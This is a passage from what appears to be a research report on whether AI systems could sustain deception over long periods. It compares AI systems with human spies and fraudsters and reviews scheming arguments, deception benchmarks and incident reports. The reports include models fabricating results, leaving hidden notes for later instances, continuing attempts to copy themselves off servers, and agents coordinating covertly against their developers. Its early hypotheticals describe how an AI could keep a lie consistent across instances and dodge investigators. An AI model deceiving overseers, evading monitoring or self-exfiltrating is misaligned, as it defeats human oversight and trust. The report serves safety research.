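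A machine could also keep this memory in a written instruction. Businesses that use a model often give every session the same opening text, which could include a line telling the model never to mention a certain fault. Anyone allowed to read that text could find the line and remove it. An instance could also leave such an instruction in persistent memory, but it would work only if later instances followed it. If the weights contained no inclination to deceive, the next instance might report the note to the user.

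The system has to keep the record of its claims in persistent memory or files, because the context window lasts only for one session. Sometimes the deceived person supplies the record himself. His email replies often include the earlier messages, so an instance can read what another instance told him earlier. But these messages don't show what the system has told anyone else.

Recognising which claims can be checked takes both general knowledge and particular facts. The weights can supply the general knowledge, such as the fact that universities keep registers of their graduates. Facts about who is asking and what that person has already seen have to come from the conversation or from stored notes. Rocha seems to have lacked such facts when he told Carolyn Chester about a meeting with her parents. Any store of information would also be incomplete. Crundwell didn't know that the city clerk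 had seen the hidden account, and an AI system couldn't account for a phone call that left no trace in its files.

Identical weights make agreement easier, but only where one answer stands out. A thousand instances with a habit of denying something can all deny it without communicating. Invented details are harder to keep consistent, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Suppose ten instances each have to invent the month when a project began, and each has a 60% chance of choosing March and a 40% chance of choosing April. All ten would choose the same month only about 0.6% of the time. People or other models who share the secret don't have the same weights, so they will need a common set of notes.

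The formula for shared secrets doesn't apply well to instances, because it assumes that each person who knows the secret talks or keeps quiet independently of the others. A question that gets one instance to reveal something will probably work on many others. A secret may therefore be much safer with a thousand instances than with a thousand human accomplices until someone finds such a question, and much less safe afterwards.

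### A constant omission

An AI system could write a weekly summary of test results for a phone app and always leave out crashes on older phones. Each week, a new instance would read the latest results, drop those crashes and adjust the totals to match. Over ten years, the system would produce 520 summaries.

The whole deception is one rule, which could be in the weights or in the standing instructions. The rule applies to new information that arrives every week, so no instance needs to know what any earlier summary said. The rule can also include a fixed answer for a manager who asks directly about older phones, such as that there are no known problems. Rocha did much the same with the government's questionnaires.

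This deception would still be easy to expose, because the manager could open the test results. It could also end by accident if the rule were in the weights and the company moved to a different model. The next summary would then probably list the crashes, and somebody might ask why they all seemed to have started that week.

### An invented project history

Suppose the system claims to have carried out a data-cleaning project that never happened, and ten people ask about it over six months. The finance officer wants to know what it cost, an engineer asks which tools it used, and a manager wants to know why it finished late. The history eventually contains twenty invented facts, which form 190 pairs. If each person has heard five facts, the system has made 50 separate claims.

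Without a record, the second instance has no access to the first one's output. It might reply that it can find no such project, or it might make up a new cost and a new reason for the delay. Neither reply would match what the first person heard.

The system would need only a small record. At twenty words an entry, all 50 claims would fit into 1,000 words, about half the length of Cherkasov's legend. If the system told everyone the same version, a list of the twenty facts would be enough, with no note of who had heard what. A developer who wanted to deceive people could put such a fixed list into the weights by training the model on it many times.

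But a story gains details as people keep asking about it. When the engineer asks who the second contractor was, an instance has to invent a name and save it before anyone else asks. Two instances answering at the same moment might save different names. The standard remedy in software is to let only one process change a record at a time. Madoff's firm had a similar advantage because its clerks typed trades into one central computer.

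The file would also be strong evidence for anyone who found it, as Cherkasov's hard drive was. If an AI system stored its invented history in a company's own files, the company could read them, though the system could disguise the record as ordinary project notes. A false project plan would both remind later instances of the story and support it.

### Ten years of short tasks

A deception that lasts ten years can be made up of short tasks. Montes memorised documents, typed them up and went to lunch every two or three weeks. Her deception lasted sixteen years, but few of the individual jobs can have taken more than a day.

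METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives models more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by timing people. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work on its own.

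In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its tasks couldn't give reliable values above that. In November METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

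Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, more than a thousand times the May figure, but that ratio doesn't measure how hard a ten-year deception would be. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. The weekly summaries are similar, since each instance can write one without the others.

The invented project is more like METR's example of a truly long task, which is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Similarly, the tenth answer about the project depends on the first nine. But if the instance can look those up in a good record, the tenth answer becomes a much shorter task.

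The difficulty with short tasks is repeating them without a slip. If each weekly summary had a 99% chance of going right, the chance of having made no slips would fall below half after 69 weeks. To have a 90% chance of getting through all 520 summaries in ten years without a slip, each one would need a 99.98% chance of going right.

METR doesn't report a horizon for even 99% reliability. In January, METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

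This arithmetic probably overstates the deceiver's difficulty. A slip ends a deception only if someone notices it and acts, and as we have seen, people seldom do. Slips also tend to cluster in particular kinds of task. Among METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A system might therefore leave out the same crashes for years without a slip, but fail whenever someone asked about them in an unusual way.

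METR's tasks are also self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas a deceiver has to deal with colleagues who forward emails and change their minds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. These rates are well below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest, though the tasks and probably the models differed.

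Models also seem weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. However, METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Working out which colleague is likely to check a story, and how, is probably more like designing tests than debugging. A system that applied one rule to everybody could mostly avoid having to work this out.

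### The argument from shallow rules

Some people doubt that an AI system would deceive anyone in this way, however much it could store. They have in mind the kind of deception that Carlsmith (2023) analysed in *Scheming AIs*, the possibility that a model might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. He calls this scheming, and it has three main requirements. The model must understand that it is a model in training. It must have goals that reach beyond the current episode, the stretch of work that training scores. And it must perform well because doing so will help it, or other AI systems, get power to pursue those goals.

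Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, if developers trained it with the standard methods of the time on long, realistic tasks. Scheming is much narrower than sustained deception. The system that leaves out crashes from habit isn't scheming, and Carlsmith notes that models could deceive people for other reasons.

Part of his case is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them, while a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers.

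Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 examples give wrong answers elsewhere, so by counting we would expect the network to fail on new problems. In practice, networks trained like this get new problems right. Training heavily favours some outcomes over others, so counting the possible outcomes is a poor way to predict which one we will get.

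They also doubt that a model has a goal stored inside it, separate from its behaviour. In their view, it learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and people may then describe the result as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched enough plans, it would probably settle on something useless, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

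Belrose and Pope make the point about shallow rules in a few lines near the end. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes only a little when the input does, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when a subtle cue shows that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

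One reader commented on the essay that this argument looks at the wrong stage. Most possible networks can't plan or deceive well, but anyone worried about very powerful AI already assumes that training has produced those abilities. The reader conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to track both the truth and the story, but thought this might be only very slight evidence against scheming.

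The claim about shallow networks also looks weaker for current models than it did in 2024. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and each step goes back into the context window, so the chain can be much longer than a single pass through the network would allow. Models have also improved without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 50% time horizon of somewhere between eight minutes and an hour when it has to answer directly. The researchers had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra did much better on several tasks that need a series of steps, including Sally-Anne puzzles, which ask where someone will look for an object that another person moved while she was away. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Solving puzzles about false beliefs also doesn't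 show that a model could maintain someone's false belief for years.

The human cases are evidence against inferring that a mind can't keep up a deception because it runs on heuristics. Montes looked up only what she could explain as part of her job, and Crundwell wrote much the same cheque for two decades. Neither had to work through a long chain of reasoning each time or change her behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Of the deceptions discussed here, only one that ends in a sudden seizure of power needs that kind of change.

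These people could also stop and think when a rule didn't fit, so their cases don't show that heuristics alone would be enough. The cases are even weaker evidence about whether training would give a machine an aim like theirs. Montes had political reasons for helping Cuba, and Crundwell wanted money for her horses. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% and Belrose and Pope's of 0.1% differ mostly because they disagree about how likely training is to produce such an aim, and studying more human spies can't settle that disagreement.

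### Exact copies and readable logs

A machine would have some advantages over a human deceiver. It can copy a file of 50 million claims without changing a word, while a clerk in Madoff's office could type a purchase as a sale by mistake. It wouldn't fidget as Montes did at office parties, and no instance has to keep the secret between tasks. Models can become less accurate as their context windows fill up, but a new session starts without that problem.

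The machine's employer can also keep fuller records than Rocha's did. Nobody has a transcript of what Rocha said at work between 1981 and 2002, but a company can log every question its AI system receives, every answer it gives and every file it opens, often along with its written reasoning. A model that needs written steps to manage a complicated lie may therefore leave its plan in the log. However, a busy system can produce far more text than its owners will ever read. They could have another AI system read the logs, but a copy of the first system might be deceptive too. Models can also do some of their reasoning without writing it down, as Astra's results show.

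An investigator can also put the same question to many instances. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the secret away, a thousand separate conversations would produce at least one slip 63% of the time. She could also save a conversation and rerun it from the same point with one thing changed. The agents who questioned Rocha had to choose the order in which to show him their photographs, and they couldn't make him forget the first one. With an AI system, they could have tried each order on a fresh copy.

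Different answers wouldn't prove deception, because honest instances vary their wording and make mistakes too. But this method should work well against the invented project if the investigator can cut the instances off from their shared notes. Each instance would then have to make up the contractor's name separately, and a thousand of them are unlikely to agree. The method would work much less well against the missing crashes, because a thousand instances with the same habit could all give the same false answer. Somebody would have to open the original test results to find those crashes.

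## What tests and incidents show about deception by AI systems over long tasks

Developers replace their models so often that nobody could yet test one for ten years. Researchers instead compress a long project into a single run, and many tests of deception consist of one question and one answer. To learn anything about sustained deception from these tests, we need to know how long the run was, whether anyone told the model to lie, who decided that it had lied, and whether it gave the same false answer when somebody asked again.

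### A simulated consultant and its manager

In *LH-Deception* ("LH" stands for long-horizon), Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a consultant working for a startup. The model under test, called the performer, gets 14 tasks in a fixed order, from analysing the market to planning a product launch, and the later tasks build on the earlier ones. A second model, the supervisor, reads each piece of work, gives feedback and allows up to three attempts at a task. After the run, a third model, the auditor, reviews the whole history and marks each interaction as deceptive or not.

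Each task has a 50% chance of including an event that makes lying tempting. In a mild version of one event, part of the data from a customer survey is missing. In the most severe version, all the main research results are gone, and an honest consultant would have to admit that he can't do the analysis. Other events are closer to instructions to lie. In one, the chief executive tells the consultants to exaggerate what they can deliver. Some of the deception may therefore not have been spontaneous.

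Xu and colleagues ran 11 models 20 times each, with the same sequences of events for every model. The supervisor scored its trust in the performer and its satisfaction with the work from −1 to 1. Both scores started at zero, and the supervisor accepted work once satisfaction reached 0.2.

| Model | Interactions marked deceptive | Average trust | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
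| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 31% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | −0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 65% | −0.68 | −0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Most of the deception was falsification, such as inventing a figure, while concealment and evasion were less common. Claude Sonnet 4 deceived least often, but the auditor rated its deceptions about as severe as most other models'.

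In general, models that deceived more earned less trust (the correlation across the 11 models is about −0.8). The test's design partly explains this, because the supervisor had instructions to watch for deception and lower its trust when it found any. Few human managers work from a list of types of deception, and the experiments on lie detection suggest that most would start out believing what they read.

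The exception, gpt-oss-120b, may matter more than the trend, because long deceptions depend on an audience that stays satisfied. It deceived in three-quarters of its interactions, nearly as often as the older DeepSeek V3, yet its average satisfaction score was above the level at which the supervisor accepts work.

Xu and colleagues also tested two of the models at four levels of pressure, from low to critical. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% to 36%, 38% and 48%. GPT-4o's rose from 46% to 58% and 65%, then fell to 51%. They noticed that under critical pressure GPT-4o tended to write statements encouraging itself to be honest, which might explain the fall. But GPT-4o's rates at high and critical pressure have standard errors of 11 and 14 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. DeepSeek V3.1's rise of 27 points is more convincing, because its standard error is about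 10.

Models that needed more attempts also deceived more often. Xu and colleagues think weaker models struggle to satisfy the supervisor and resort to deception. Deception could also have caused the extra attempts, since the supervisor was supposed to mark down work it thought deceptive, and rejected work leads to another attempt.

The runs were fairly short. Ten that human experts later checked had 155 interactions in total, or about 16 each. Montes, by comparison, met her handlers more than 200 times. A run of 16 interactions probably fits in a context window, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model could keep a story consistent from one session to the next.

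In one run, Qwen3 cited files from an earlier task without saying where they came from, and the supervisor praised the work. In the next task, the startup's board demanded proof that the product was ready for large companies. Qwen3 attributed 33% of lost customers to one cause and cited a file that didn't contain the figure. Xu and colleagues call this a "chain of deception", in which small lapses grow into fabrication if nobody corrects them.

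Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the same mistake more often. The supervisor told it to name the round whenever it cited a file from an earlier one. Two tasks later, Gemini wrote that it had "internalized the requirements for sentence-level traceability" and then failed to name the round again. It did the same three tasks after that. This is closer to a bad habit than a cover story, because Gemini didn't have to remember anything false to keep doing it.

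### Who decides that a model has lied

Qwen3's figure of 33% might have been an honest mistake. Language models often produce false figures when they have no reason to mislead anyone, and the auditor saw only the performer's output, not any private reasoning.

Xu and colleagues answer that they told the auditor to count something as deception only if there was a plausible intent to mislead for advantage. They treat a false statement connected with an event as strategic because the event gives the performer a reason to lie. But a motive doesn't show that the performer acted on it, since a model that invents figures when there is no such event will also invent them during one.

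It would help to compare these runs with runs that had no events. Xu and colleagues replied that such runs would still involve temptation, because wanting to satisfy the supervisor is itself an incentive. That is fair, but the comparison would still show how much the events add. *AgentDecept* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, pairing tasks under pressure with matched tasks that have the same objective and no pressure. It also covers agents that use software tools, which LH-Deception leaves out, and records whether an agent later corrects a misleading claim. *DecepEval* (2026) also includes long workflows in which agents report their progress and correct errors.

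The measured rates of deception also depend heavily on the setting. When Xu and colleagues replaced the startup with a programming contest that the performer had to organise, o4-mini's rate rose from 31% to 56%, o3's from 41% to 62% and GPT-4o's from 64% to 89%. The three models ranked in the same order in both settings, so the test seems to pick up a real difference between them. But ordering welcome kits seems unlikely to give a model more reason to deceive than courting investors does, and the increase makes comparisons with other tests risky. For example, GPT-4o scored 29% on a single-turn test called DeceptionBench, and we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the length of the run and how much from different tasks and definitions.

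There is better evidence that length affects detection. Xu and colleagues tested four models, comparing an auditor that saw only the step after an event with one that saw the history. The measured rate of deception was higher with the history for all four models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 13 for GPT-4o. Some omissions became visible only several turns later.

To check the auditor, three experts labelled the 155 interactions themselves. Their agreement with the auditor, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Separately, an expert spent three hours reviewing a single run of 16 interactions and disagreed with the auditor about one. The performer had proposed a threshold that wasn't in its source. The auditor called this falsification, but the expert considered it harmless.

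These checks are good evidence that the auditor applied the definition of deception much as people would, but they don't show whether the definition separates lies from mistakes, or whether a human manager would have reacted like the simulated one. The auditor was also told to look for contradictions between rounds, so it would have had more trouble finding a consistent false story. The results may therefore overrepresent clumsy deceivers, as the lists of arrested spies do.

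Using a model as a judge is riskier when it might have a reason to mislead. In August 2026, outside investigators examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no specific cases of it lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it". Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, also said the AI analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous", as reported in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

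### Asking a model about its own deception

Few tests question a model about a lie it has already told. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did this with OpenAI's o1. It gave models a goal and put them in a situation where deceiving people would help achieve it. Once o1 had behaved deceptively, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

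If each answer were independent, a model with an 85% chance of keeping up the lie on each question would have about a 20% chance of keeping it up through ten. But the answers aren't independent, because each lie stays in the context window, where the model can read it before answering again. Rocha, by contrast, had to repeat his denial after gaps of several years. The models Apollo tested were also pursuing what Xu and colleagues describe as a single, contained objective, so they had no growing story to keep track of.

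Apollo later tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and reported that it, too, sometimes doubled down when asked about its deception. Several studies from 2026 measure how often newer models deceive in the first place. In one of them, *Evolving Deception*, models bid against each other, and their deception rates in single-round bidding were above 84% even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't make it win more often.

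*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a repeated game in which agents announced what they would do next. They broke 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% with it. Some of the broken announcements may have been changes of plan rather than lies. Letting the agents remember their neighbours' behaviour made little difference to the overall rate. Each announcement covered only the next turn, so an agent could lie every turn without having to keep up any one lie.

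These rates are not comparable with o1's 85%, which covers only what happened after o1 had deceived someone. A model that often lies but immediately confesses would do badly in the bidding study and well in Apollo's follow-up questions.

### False identities under interrogation

A declassified CIA report from 1954 describes how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. They asked connected questions about the suspect's life, confronted him with outside facts and made him tell the same story repeatedly. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three techniques to persona agents, AI systems that play an assigned person, often in place of human research participants.

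The researchers knew they were questioning AI systems, so the agents weren't deceiving anyone. Some personas were invented, and others were based on real people, including public figures. Like Cherkasov, the agents had to answer questions about lives they hadn't lived.

Kim and colleagues interrogated eight groups of ten personas and put 63 real people through the same process. Each interrogation began with ten basic questions, such as year of birth and number of children. Another model then asked forty more, building each on the earlier answers and checking names and places on the web, and finally repeated the ten basic questions. A model also did the judging in this study. The researchers also asked the agents the basic questions in a fresh session.

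| Group | Answers that didn't contradict earlier ones | Questions properly answered | Same basic facts in a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 94% | 86% | – |
| DeepPersona | 98% | 62% | 92% |
| Human Simulacra | 88% | 74% | 87% |
| Nemotron | 97% | 71% | 84% |
| Descriptive Persona | 97% | 60% | 82% |
| Twin 2K 500 | 98% | 38% | 79% |
| OpenCharacter | 54% | 11% | 59% |
| Character.ai | 75% | 81% | 55% |
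| Consistent LLM | 96% | 20% | 31% |

Five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than real people did. Human liars in experiments were also at least as consistent as truth-tellers, but the agents could achieve this more easily because they left more questions unanswered. Kim and colleagues mark them down for this, since an agent that won't answer can't stand in for a survey participant. Leaving questions unanswered might still help a deceiver. Romand also said little about his work, which helped him keep up his deception for years, though he was presumably more skilful at it than Consistent LLM, which often gave irrelevant replies.

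Some contradictions appeared only when three statements were compared. One agent named its spouse, said the spouse had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on their marriage certificate. No two of those statements conflict, so a test that compared answers in pairs would have missed the contradiction. Other failures were simpler, such as a birth year that changed from 1999 to 1944 during a single conversation.

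The last column is the most relevant to a long deception. Within a session, most of the groups repeated their basic facts about as reliably as people did, because their earlier answers were still available to them. In a new session, the best group gave the same answer 92% of the time. If the ten answers were independent, all of them would match in only about 43% of new sessions. These basic facts were the easiest to keep consistent. A detail the agent had made up in passing, like the name of the second contractor in the invented project, would probably change more often.

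Randomness in how the models choose words explains only part of this. Kim and colleagues repeated the new-session test for seven groups with that randomness switched off and the questions in a different order. Five groups became slightly more consistent and two became much less so. Reordering the questions may therefore be enough to change the answers, which would help an investigator catch a deceiver.

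### Personas with a written memory

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites studies in which personas drifted towards a similar, average identity as conversations grew longer. On this account, an agent playing a bitter retired sailor would gradually come to sound like everyone else. This might not expose a deceiver whose cover was an ordinary office worker, but it would be a problem for one playing a fierce anti-communist, as Rocha did.

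Developers counter drift by keeping a written record of the identity. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a system that records each persona's identity, manner of speaking and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a separate component updates the record from the latest conversation, and the model works from that record and the recent dialogue instead of rereading everything. Cherkasov's written legend served a similar purpose but fell years out of date. An automatic record would have included his claim to Johns Hopkins that he was an orphan, and might have reminded him of it before he reported his father's death a second time.

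A record of facts may not be enough to keep up a long deception. *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency* (2026) distinguishes remembering facts from keeping a consistent persona, which also involves style and behaviour. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that keeping commitments requires memory tied to a stable self, and that current agents tend to lack this across long sessions. Many deceptions would not require a stable self, however, since an AI system that leaves crashes out of its weekly summaries, for example, only needs to keep applying one rule.

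Tests of persistent memory are still short compared with the deceptions in this report. To keep up a false story, a system has to update its memory when a new excuse replaces an old one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that one earlier benchmark allowed for such updates in at most two sessions, and another in at most three. If each session stood for one of Montes's meetings, three sessions would cover about two months at most.

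### Notes left for later instances

An instance of a model can also write a record for a later instance, and developers have reported models doing this. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Apollo had tested an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. As quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Apollo found it fabricating legal documents and "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo advised against deploying that version.

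Apollo's instructions invited the relevant kind of reasoning, so the behaviour wasn't fully spontaneous and is weaker evidence than it sounds. Apollo also thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. A note to later instances works only if they follow it.

In another passage of the card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue when it believed it had already begun a viable attempt to copy itself off the company's servers. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model. If that is right, the later instance was following instructions and may have had no lasting aim of its own, so anyone who could edit the notes might have been able to redirect it.

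OpenAI's agents provided a much larger example in 2026. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that they had begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it in early July, but the agents started a new message board on July 8. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by July 13.

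The agents made this external record themselves, and it worked well enough for hundreds of them to use at once. That removes one reason to think separate instances couldn't share a story. The number of messages doesn't show that they did share one, or that they could have kept it consistent in front of a sceptical person. The board also gave investigators tens of thousands of messages to read, a far worse leak than Cherkasov's hard drive.

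### How long the known cases lasted

No known deception by an AI system has lasted nearly as long as the human cases. The OpenAI agents' activity went unnoticed for about two months, according to The Indian Express, while the median workplace fraud in the ACFE's study lasted a year and Rocha's deception lasted four decades. Even the two months aren't directly comparable, because many different agents took part in separate runs. For much of that time nobody was asking them questions, so they had little need for a cover story.

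Many shorter cases of deception have occurred outside tests designed to tempt a model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. An agent that fabricates a result has deceived someone, but it may never have to defend that result in a later session.

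The lack of long cases is weak evidence that AI systems can't produce them, because there hasn't been enough time for one. The same was true of the Americans who began spying shortly before Herbig's study ended. A deception that Claude Opus 4 began on the day Anthropic released it would still be less than two years old.
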